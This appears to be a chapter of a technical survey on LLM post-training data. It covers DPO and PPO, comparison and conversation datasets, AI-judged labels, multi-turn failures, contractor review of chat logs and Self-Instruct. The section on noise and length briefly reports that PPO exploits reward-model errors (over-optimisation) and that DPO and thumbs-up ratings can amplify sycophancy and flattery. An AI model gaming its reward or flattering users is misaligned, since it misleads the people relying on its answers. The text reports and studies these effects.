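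DPO takes less computation than PPO because it doesn't require training a reward model or generating new answers during training. PPO has the advantage of giving the chatbot feedback on its current answers, while DPO uses a fixed set of older ones. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model both ways on each of five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks, with its biggest lead, 2.9 points, in coding. Models trained with PPO were also far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step. The dataset mattered more than the algorithm, with about 9 points between the best and worst of the 14 datasets they tried with DPO.

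### What a demonstration can't carry

Unlike SFT, training on a comparison can lower the probability of a specific answer that someone judged worse. If the two answers are similar except for an invented date, the parts they share largely cancel, and most of the training signal comes from the date.

Comparisons can also cover answers written by the model being trained, which are called "on-policy" answers. A demonstration shows what a labeller or a teacher model would have written, and it may contain none of the mistakes the trained model tends to make. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. It reports that DPO worked better when some of the compared answers came from the SFT model instead of only from other models.

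Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, measured the effect of on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained. They used AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers and the scoring corrects for length. With good preferred answers, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor preferred answers, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Feedback on a model's own mistakes therefore seems to help more when the data also contains better answers to learn from.

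People can often recognise quality they couldn't produce. A labeller who can't write a good sonnet or clean code may still be able to pick the better of two. Rafailov and colleagues note that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. But a labeller who can't follow a proof can't reliably judge between two proofs, and may pick the one that is written more confidently.

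### How much comparisons improve a tuned model

In the InstructGPT study, labellers rated plain GPT-3 worst, GPT-3 with a good opening prompt better, the SFT model better still, and the models trained with PPO best. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time over plain GPT-3 and 71% of the time over the prompted version. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

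Those figures combine the effects of demonstrations and comparisons. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time, which is a better measure of what comparisons added. Even this may overstate their effect, because most of the demonstration prompts came from labellers, while most of the prompts in the later stage came from customers. The test also used customers' prompts, so some of the gain probably came from training on similar prompts.

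More recent projects publish scores after each stage. The table shows scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and for the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Olmo 3, whose scores Ettinger and colleagues report. Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO, and the final reinforcement learning stage, in that order.

| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open requests, AI judge) | 12.4 / 33.5 / 34.5 | 21.8 / 43.3 / 40.9 |
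| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 65.1 / 79.6 / 87.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions, such as a word limit) | 72.8 / 81.1 / 82.4 | 81.7 / 82.0 / 85.6 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 81.4 / 78.6 / 79.2 | 69.8 / 72.9 / 77.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.9 / 68.7 / 68.2 | 67.1 / 69.1 / 69.1 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 29.3 / 29.3 / 29.1 | 16.5 / 20.7 / 14.1 |

DPO improved answers to open requests the most, at least roughly doubling both models' win rates. Mathematics scores also rose a lot, while knowledge scores changed much less. The pattern holds for larger models. With DPO, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 26.3 to 49.6 for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and from 30.4 to 49.8 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

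Ivison and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 14 datasets. The best raised the SFT model's scores for instruction following and truthfulness by more than 8 points each, but its factual knowledge scores hardly changed.

These gains may not come from the comparisons themselves. An AI judge assigns the AlpacaEval scores, and AI judges also labelled much of the training data, so some of the rise may reflect preferences that the judges share. More importantly, many of the preferred answers came from models stronger than the one being trained, so DPO could be an indirect way of imitating those models.

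Ettinger and colleagues tested this second possibility on the reasoning version of Olmo 3, using answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong model. When they trained the SFT model to imitate the answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead paired each answer with one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO, the average rose to 72.9. Both runs used the same Qwen3 32B answers, so the gain must have come from the contrast with the weaker ones.

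The DPO stage still improved scores when reinforcement learning followed it. SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 71.9 on a similar set of tests, and adding DPO between them raised the score to 74.1, though each figure comes from a single run.

Comparisons are also a poor substitute for demonstrations. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, applied DPO to the base model Mistral-7B with and without SFT first. The model scored 6.75 out of 10 on MT-Bench with SFT and 4.92 without it. The size of the gap depends on the loss. With KTO, which needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label on each answer, the scores were 6.65 with SFT and 6.1 without it.

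How many comparisons a model needs is less clear. Saeidi and colleagues got their best MT-Bench scores with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs, and more data made the models slightly worse. Lambert and colleagues kept seeing gains as they added prompts, and used about 271,000 pairs for the smallest Tülu 3. New prompts helped, but expanding a set from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by forming more pairs of answers to the same prompts brought no improvement on average. Ettinger and colleagues tune the amount of data as a setting, because too much DPO can undo its earlier gains.

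### Which half of the pair matters

The Olmo 3 result follows an idea from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta") even if both are worse than what the model already writes.

Their simplest experiment used an easily counted quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. A small Llama model averaged 5.9 headings before training.

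| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pulled the model towards the number of headings in the example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to use more headings, and it kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading, even though no training answer had more than three.

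The same approach worked for general ability. Geng and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after SFT and trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They always labeled the larger model's answer as better, without judging individual pairs. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training instead on the official Tülu 3 comparisons, which used answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. In another test, a Llama model improved slightly when they trained it to prefer its own answers over those of a smaller model from the same family, and got worse when they reversed the labels.

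They then built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes. Results improved as the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The preferred answers had to be roughly as good as those of the model being trained, but making them better than that added little. Two datasets made the model worse. Their preferred answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model, and their rejected answers came from models that were also much stronger than the one being trained. The probability of both kinds of answer fell during DPO, so the model may have been learning to avoid good writing.

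Geng and colleagues prove that the method works with high probability in a simplified case, where a student classifier learns from two weaker teachers. The better teacher is closer to the truth, so a step towards it and away from the worse one goes partly in the right direction. The teachers' errors add noise to the step, but in a model with many dimensions this noise rarely lines up with the student's own errors. Training still has to stop before the student starts to learn the teachers' mistakes.

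Pan and colleagues conclude instead that the quality of the preferred answer matters most. They also started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after SFT, and used a reward model to grade several answers to each prompt. Improving the preferred answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between the preferred and rejected answers was roughly constant. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred answers fixed raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

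They also tested DPO with fixed preferred answers while the model kept generating new rejected answers during training. They show mathematically that for small β this is close to SFT on the preferred answers. Lowering the probability of a model's own random outputs mostly cancels out on average, because its probabilities must still add up to one. This version of DPO raised the win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%, and plain SFT raised it to 35.8%.

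Both studies found that widening an already clear gap between preferred and rejected answers does little. They differ on whether the preferred answers should be better than what the model can write, and the choice of test probably explains much of the difference. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which have right answers. The large effects in the other study are on AlpacaEval 2, whose judge probably gives high scores to much the same qualities as the reward model that graded the training answers. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, better preferred answers added only 0.7 to 2.8 points.

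The findings on imitation probably conflict because the models had already learned different things. Pan and colleagues' model could improve a lot on AlpacaEval by copying good chat answers. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 had already trained on about 2.3 million demonstrations, and Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new answers were weaker than those demonstrations. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* supports this explanation. It estimates how each pair affects a model's results on held-out data, and finds that a pair that helps one model can harm another.

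Olmo 3's developers ran into the same issue when they updated an older recipe for its instruction-following version. They used a better AI judge and better models to write the answers, but the results got worse. They attributed this to a lack of contrast, since nearly all the answers were now good. They recovered the gains by including answers from weak models for every prompt and always using the worst answer as the rejected one.

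### Noise, length and gaming the score

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so their comparisons are noisy. If every labeller had the same chance of siding with the majority on any pair, that chance would be about 84%, and roughly one label in six would go against the majority. This noise limits how accurately the reward model can predict labellers' choices. Its accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose comparisons it was trained on and 69.6% for other labellers, close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

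Random mistakes do little harm because they average out over many pairs. Always labelling the larger model's answer as better produces many such mistakes, but the resulting data was still as good as data labelled by GPT-4o. Splitting the judgement into parts can also reduce noise. Ivison and colleagues found that comparisons built from separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty tend to work better than those built from one overall verdict. HelpSteer, a set of 9,270 human comparisons of this kind, did as well as a human-labelled set 17 times its size. But some disagreement reflects real differences in what people want, and a single score per answer hides those differences.

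Consistent biases are worse than random noise because more data reinforces them. Length is the best-known example. Human and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, and larger models write longer ones, so the preferred answer is usually longer whether a judge chooses it or developers take it from the larger model. The heading experiment shows how much DPO can amplify a small but consistent difference in style. DPO can also amplify sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO.

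Developers correct for length in the data, the loss or the test. Ettinger and colleagues kept only those chat comparisons in which the two answers differed by at most 100 tokens. Lambert and colleagues changed the loss, dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its answer:

L = −log σ((β / |y_w|) log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − (β / |y_l|) log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Without this division, a long answer can build up a large log-ratio from many tiny changes in its tokens' probabilities. Of the three losses they compared in early experiments, including ordinary DPO, only this one improved the model overall.

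Another problem is that a reward model only estimates what people prefer. PPO searches for answers with high scores, including some that the reward model overrates. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising but people's opinion of the answers doesn't, which is known as over-optimisation. The standard protection is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model, so that it is trained on the kind of text it now scores.

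The evidence is mixed on whether a better reward model also helps. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. The chatbot's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%, but its average over all tests rose by only 0.6 points. Training the smaller reward model on a larger mix of comparisons raised its score on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, from 61.0 to 79.8. Yet the chatbot trained with it did slightly worse than before. RewardBench uses fixed answers, so it probably doesn't measure how well a reward model scores the unusual answers a chatbot produces during training.

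Even a perfectly accurate reward can make a model worse in some ways if it covers only part of what people want. When Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on checkable instructions, the model got better at following them but worse at open-ended requests. Mixing in other tasks, including chat answers scored by an AI judge, prevented that decline. The model then earned less reward on each kind of training task but did at least as well on the tests.

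### Human labels and AI labels

InstructGPT's comparisons came from people, but most comparisons in open projects now come from AI judges. Song describes the same shift across the research literature, mainly for reasons of cost and consistency. One well-known example is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles.

The most influential recipe for comparison data is UltraFeedback's. In the version that Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3, four models from a large pool answer each prompt. GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating becomes the preferred one, and a random lower-scoring answer becomes the rejected one.

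Geng and colleagues put the cost of these labels at about $10,000, or about four cents per prompt. Human labellers can't match that price, because even if one needed only a minute to read and rate four answers, the same money would pay about $2.20 an hour.

AI judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate of around 65% agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators, compared with 73% among InstructGPT's labellers, although the two figures come from different tasks. The choice of AI judge also seems to matter little. Lambert and colleagues had five AI judges label the same 10,000 prompts, and the models trained on their labels had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

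Ivison and colleagues' experiments allow a comparison of the resulting models. All of these started from the same SFT model and used DPO.

| Training data | Who judged | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Crowd workers | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, AI labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | Users' votes | 500,000 | 57.8 |
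| HelpSteer | Human annotators | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF (from Anthropic) | Crowd workers | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |

The datasets also differ in their prompts, in the models that wrote the answers and in whether judges rated each quality separately, so UltraFeedback's lead doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than people. The two AlpacaFarm sets give the fairest comparison of AI and human labels, because they come from one project. The AI-labelled set led by 0.7 points, but it had twice as many labels. The tests may also favour AI labels, because the instruction-following score includes AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge. The safest conclusion is that AI labels cost far less than human ones and are about as useful for improving scores on these benchmarks.

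AI judges have their own biases, and Song lists remedies for several. Judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, so developers can use a judge from a different family. The order of the answers also influences them, so developers can show each pair in both orders. Using a panel of different models can average out their individual biases.

Some developers now label much of their comparison data without a judge. Olmo 3's instruction-following version used about 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged and another 125,000 in which the larger model's answer was automatically preferred. The developers found that the two kinds of pairs complemented each other. Preferring the larger model's answer is free and agrees with GPT-4o's verdict 80.5% of the time, but it works only for qualities that improve as models get larger, and it doesn't let developers choose which values separate a preferred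 answer from a rejected one.

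## What conversation datasets add

Conversation datasets record users' own questions and how those users reacted to the answers. The labels in comparison datasets usually come from paid workers or AI judges, who didn't ask the question and have no use for the answer.

### How developers collect conversations

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset built on a website where more than 13,500 volunteers wrote opening prompts, replied as the user or the assistant, and rated other people's messages. Each task covered a single message, so each turn could come from a different person, and several people could answer the same message. The messages therefore form trees, in which an opening prompt branches into alternative replies, each of which can branch again. Any path down from the opening prompt is a conversation. Volunteers also ranked the alternative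 replies, so the dataset provides comparison data as well. It has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, but only 10,968 of its 66,497 trees are complete. Another 52,159 contain only an opening prompt, because writing prompts was a particularly popular task.

LMSYS, a group of university researchers, created the well-known open chatbot Vicuna in 2023 by training a LLaMA base model on about 70,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT (*Vicuna*). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a later ShareGPT collection that contained 125,000 conversations after cleaning.

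The two largest datasets are logs of free chat services. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave anonymous users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for their transcripts. (This is a different Zhao from the one behind *Long Is More for Alignment*.) For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) logged five months of traffic on a site where people could chat with any of 25 models or compare two side by side.

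Zhao and colleagues compared all four sets. A turn here is one user message and its reply. The toxicity figures come from OpenAI's moderation filter.

| Set | Conversations | Average turns | Languages | Turns in English | Toxic user turns | Toxic chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 46,283 | 2.34 | 11 | 56% | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 3.51 | 41 | 92% | 0.16% | 0.28% |
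| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 65 | 78% | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 2.54 | 68 | 53% | 6.05% | 5.18% |

(The language counts are lower than the developers' own, which are 35 for OpenAssistant and 154 for LMSYS-Chat-1M, apparently because this comparison leaves out rare languages.)

The differences in toxicity probably reflect how each dataset was collected. OpenAssistant had moderators, and ShareGPT's users chose which chats to share. The free services required no account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own names. About 89% of the toxic user turns in WildChat were sexual. The filter also misses a lot of toxic content. Adding a second detector raises the share of toxic user turns in WildChat to 10.46%, and Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations that the filter had passed.

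Consent varies too. OpenAssistant's volunteers knew they were writing for a public dataset. WildChat's users had to accept an agreement and then confirm in a pop-up window that the developers could publish their data. LMSYS-Chat-1M relies on the website's terms of use. ShareGPT's users chose to publish their chats, but that isn't obviously the same as agreeing that someone may train a model on them. Vicuna's developers downloaded those chats through the site's public interface.

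### Three uses of one log

Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a weekend in Oslo and gets 40 items. The user replies that the list is far too long, and that the trip is in January with only a small backpack. The chatbot cuts the list to ten items, and the user says thanks. (The example is invented.)

A developer can keep the user's messages and have a better model write new answers, as Olmo 3's developers did with WildChat. The value then lies in the users' requests, which often leave out details. WildChat's user messages average 296 tokens, against 20 for Alpaca's model-written instructions, and many of WildChat's are ambiguous or mix languages. Zhao and colleagues tested coverage by training a model on each dataset's opening prompts and measuring how well it predicted the other datasets' prompts. The WildChat model predicted OpenAssistant's and ShareGPT's prompts better than any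 model except those trained on the same dataset it was tested on. Zheng and colleagues suggest writing new answers to LMSYS-Chat-1M's prompts, and other researchers have since done so.

The developer can also use the chatbot's replies as demonstrations. SFT then raises the probability of both packing lists, including the one the user disliked, unless someone filters it out. Even so, unfiltered logs work fairly well. Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on raw WildChat conversations, and it scored 6.35 on MT-Bench, against 6.13 for Vicuna and 6.26 for Meta's official chat version. (The official version, which had also been through RLHF, did better in head-to-head comparisons.)

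But the replies can only be as good as the models that wrote them. Zheng and colleagues trained the same base model on two sets of conversations. It scored 6.03 after training on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and 5.86 after training on 39,000 user-upvoted conversations with open models. The second set was smaller, so the difference isn't entirely due to quality. LMSYS-Chat-1M may also contain some of the test questions.

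The third use is to turn the user's reaction into a comparison. The complaint shows that the 40-item list failed, and why. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, automated this for WildChat:

1. GPT-4 read 148,715 multi-turn conversations and looked for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision or a complaint about an error. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447.
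2. GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted. In the Oslo example, this might be a short list for a winter trip with little luggage.
3. The conversation up to the disappointing answer became the prompt, and that answer became the rejected one.
4. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer with the summary in its instructions, along with a reminder that the response should be safe.

This gave 20,281 pairs. In a second version, the model to be trained generated both answers and received the summary only when generating the preferred one.

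Shi and colleagues trained three small chat models on the pairs, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, corrected for length, for the versions with GPT-4's answers. The UltraFeedback column gives results for the same models after training on 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts with new GPT-4 answers.

| Model | Before | WildFeedback | UltraFeedback |
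|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 |

User complaints produce data about as good as the standard recipe, and slightly better for two models out of three. On test conversations in which users had complained, the Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback won 45.5% of comparisons with its UltraFeedback counterpart and lost 38.8%. The feedback may not explain all of this advantage, because many of the rejected WildFeedback answers came from GPT-3.5, which gave the pairs more contrast than UltraFeedback's, where GPT-4 wrote both answers.

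No user ever saw the preferred answers, so the data records what people disliked and GPT-4's guess at what they would have liked. That guess can also draw on information missing from the prompt. If the preferred packing list includes thermal underwear, the model learns to assume winter when nobody has mentioned it. Reactions are also a biased sample, since unhappy users comment more often than happy ones, and some are unhappy because the chatbot refused a harmful request. Thumbs-up ratings can also reward flattery.

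### Requests that arrive in pieces

Most chatbots are much better at answering a complete request than one that a user fills in gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 test instructions into pieces. In one, a school maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user first asked how long Jay would take to get ready for the snowball fight, then gave the other facts one message at a time. If the melting rate comes last, a model that answers before then will give three hours instead of the correct five.

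Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and summaries, scores fell by an average of 39% when the task was given in pieces over several turns. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in one message, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the cause. Two turns were enough to cause the drop, and the two reasoning models did no better than the rest.

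Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. With split instructions, the models' best runs were only 16% worse than with complete ones, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then stick to their earlier answers. A further test supports this account. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 on four of the tasks with complete instructions and 59.1 with split ones. When the user restated all the instructions in a last message, its average rose only to 76.6.

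The simulated users were in some ways easier for the models to handle than real ones, since they never wandered off topic and always supplied every fact in the end. Newer models have improved only a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on these models, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. The largest gains were in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

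Long conversations also test whether a model keeps to what the user said earlier. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns, based on six kinds of failure found in a commercial chatbot's logs. In one dialogue, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks for easy flowers to keep at home. A good answer has to leave out lilies, which are poisonous to cats. GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. Ye and colleagues chose the dialogues from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so this isn't an everyday success rate.

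Forgetting was only one of the problems. Grok 4.5 took the cat into account and left out the lilies, but recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. Models were also bad at withholding a response until the user's conditions were met. In one dialogue, the user sets formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine, then asks for the quarantine plan before any of them has been met. On tasks like this, the best model earned 64.8% of the available credit, and longer reasoning helped less than on the other kinds of task.

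### What multi-turn training changes

Post-training sets consist mostly of single exchanges, which may explain some of these failures. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They put up to seven related requests before a question that made sense by itself. An AI judge then compared the model's answer with the one it gave when asked the question alone. If the model handles conversations as well as single questions, the judge should prefer the in-conversation answer about half the time.

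Graf and colleagues made training data by taking single prompts from WildChat and having GPT-4.1 write paraphrases or related requests to serve as earlier turns. Their set of 20,000 conversations also includes chats in which a model played the user.

| Training | Wins against own single-turn answers | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.1% | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT, then 10,000 multi-turn conversations | 42.9% | 76.7 | 61.4 |
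| DPO, single-turn pairs only | 35.0% | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO with 10,000 multi-turn pairs added | 41.2% | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO with 20,000 multi-turn pairs added | 44.2% | 82.8 | 68.0 |

A small amount of multi-turn data closed much of the gap, in line with LIMA's improvement after 30 dialogues. Training on the conversations as demonstrations lowered the model's scores on both single-turn tests by about five points, but using them as comparisons barely lowered them. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more on the quality of the model writing the answers, which fits the earlier findings on weak preferred answers.

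In that test a model could safely ignore the earlier turns, but two other experiments trained models on requests whose information was spread across several turns. *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses SFT to teach a model to wait while information is missing. At the last turn, the model learns to reproduce the answer it would have given to the complete request in a single message. Four of the five models then reached 94% to 99% of their own single-message accuracy. The fifth exceeded 100%, but only because its single-message accuracy had fallen. This suggests that the models already had the ability, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

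*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) addresses how models recover from errors. The researchers split grade-school maths problems into several messages and, in some conversations, simulated the correction of a mistake. Reinforcement learning on these conversations improved multi-turn results without harming single-turn ones, and the benefit carried over to other tasks.

Asking for clarification has proved harder to train. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) finds that current models notice when a problem lacks information but underestimate how much is missing, and stop asking before they can determine the answer. Learning when to ask also appears to be easier than using the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), models trained on conversations with clarifying questions chose correctly between asking and answering about 94% of the time, but only about 35% of their final answers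 were correct, and only 16% to 20% on ambiguous questions. Training on longer conversations made little difference.

None of these gains required real conversations, since models or software can split up a request or invent earlier turns. Real logs are more useful for learning which requests people make and what annoys them about the answers.

### Unusual users and old answers

The people in the logs aren't typical. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers trying out new models, so *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions. WildChat's users mostly found it through Reddit or Hugging Face, a site for AI developers. A few very active volunteers wrote a large share of OpenAssistant, and the volunteers who answered a survey were overwhelmingly male.

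The two big logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, differ in what people use chatbots for. Most questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M concern coding and software, while in a sample of WildChat's English conversations 62% were requests for writing help and only 7% were about code. A developer would get a very different picture of what people want from a chatbot depending on which log they trained on. Some of the traffic also isn't conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a later release of WildChat that runs to July 2025, but drops everything from September 2024 on because of huge, irregular spikes in traffic.

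The replies in conversation datasets quickly become outdated. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in 76% of WildChat's conversations, and nearly half of LMSYS-Chat-1M's conversations are with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Writing new replies helps, but it works best for the first message, because later messages respond to the original replies. If a new model gives the Oslo traveller a short packing list, the traveller's complaint about the original list's length no longer makes sense. Graf and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the first turn of each WildChat conversation.

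### Privacy and human reviewers

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't publish. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from WildChat, and replaced each IP address with a code. They acknowledge that researchers could still use the codes to link one person's conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* does so to study how people's habits change.

Companies hold far larger logs, and people read some of them. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a September report for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to describe how OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarises what the user wants, and rates and critiques several generated replies. In effect, OpenAI is making comparison data from its conversation logs, partly to make ChatGPT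 less sycophantic.

The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories", which can include where the person lives and what they have used ChatGPT for before. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the content private, so they presumably didn't expect a human to read it.

OpenAI told 404 Media that it uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information from conversations before contractors see them. It acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes, and its description of the model lists unusual identifiers and short texts among the weak points. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users about human review, and pointed to a help page only after the story came out. Anthropic confirmed that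 it also uses human reviewers for users who have switched the setting on, and Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

Constantin argues that removing usernames doesn't settle the legal question in Europe. In September 2025, in a case that didn't involve OpenAI, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company collecting people's data must tell them at that time who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them.

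## How models write their own instruction data

Real conversations raise privacy problems, and paid writers are expensive. Developers can avoid these problems by having a language model write the instructions, the answers or both. Many of these methods build on an algorithm from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022).

### The Self-Instruct algorithm

The algorithm starts with a pool of 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote. Each task has an instruction and one instance, meaning an output and, where the task needs one, an input. GPT-3, the base model, then enlarges the pool by repeating four steps:

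1. Software picks eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two generated in earlier rounds. It lists them as Tasks 1 to 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the text with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list.
2. A second prompt contains 31 instructions, each marked as a classification task or not. (A classification task has a small set of possible answers, such as "spam" and "not spam".) GPT-3 marks the new instruction in the same way.
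3. GPT-3 writes instances, again after seeing examples. For most tasks it writes the input first and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the output first and then an input to match.
4. Software filters the results. It adds an instruction to the pool only if its overlap with every existing instruction is below 0.7 on a measure called ROUGE-L. It also drops instructions that mention images or graphs, duplicate instances, and outputs that merely repeat the input.

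None of this requires a model that follows instructions, because a base model only has to continue a numbered list.

Writing the output first in step 3 corrects a bias toward one label. When GPT-3 wrote inputs first for a task such as detecting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. Starting from each label in turn produces both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

Here is a task that GPT-3 really generated, with the result of each step.

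| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| New instruction | "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels." |
| Classification task? | No, since the possible answers don't form a short list |
| Input | Word = "hello" |
| Output | Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2 |
| Filter | Kept |

In its usual form, ROUGE-L compares two texts of m and n words by the length of the longest sequence of words (LCS) that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps:

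ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

Suppose GPT-3 later writes the same instruction with "consonants" in place of "vowels". The two share 11 of their 12 words, so the score is 22/24, or 0.92, and the filter drops the new one even though it is a different task. "How many letters and vowels does this word have?" rewords the original task but scores only 0.19, so the filter keeps it. The filter therefore ensures variety of wording, which is only a rough guide to variety of tasks.

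### What GPT-3 produced

The process yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances for about $600 in fees to OpenAI. The outputs averaged only 19 words.

One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions, with one instance each, and found that 92% described a valid task. The input suited the instruction in 79% of cases, the output was correct in 58%, and all three parts were sound in 54%. One faulty instruction read "The house on fire! go!" In another case the instruction was valid, but GPT-3 answered the question "What is your salary?" with Python code.

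The audit may even overstate how many tasks are valid. The paper lists a task about tying shoelaces as fully valid, although the last steps in the answer are to wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the loose end.

Training on this data nevertheless brought GPT-3 close to an early version of InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty outputs were still partly correct or in the right format. Before this training, GPT-3 usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop. A demonstration that miscounts the vowels in "hello" still shows a model how to give a short answer and then stop.

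GPT-3 can learn from these outputs, even though it wrote them itself, because its prompt contained several worked examples that the training data leaves out. Training therefore teaches the model to do the tasks without those examples, which it couldn't do before. The factual errors probably do limited damage because GPT-3 was already likely to give those answers, so they add little to the loss.

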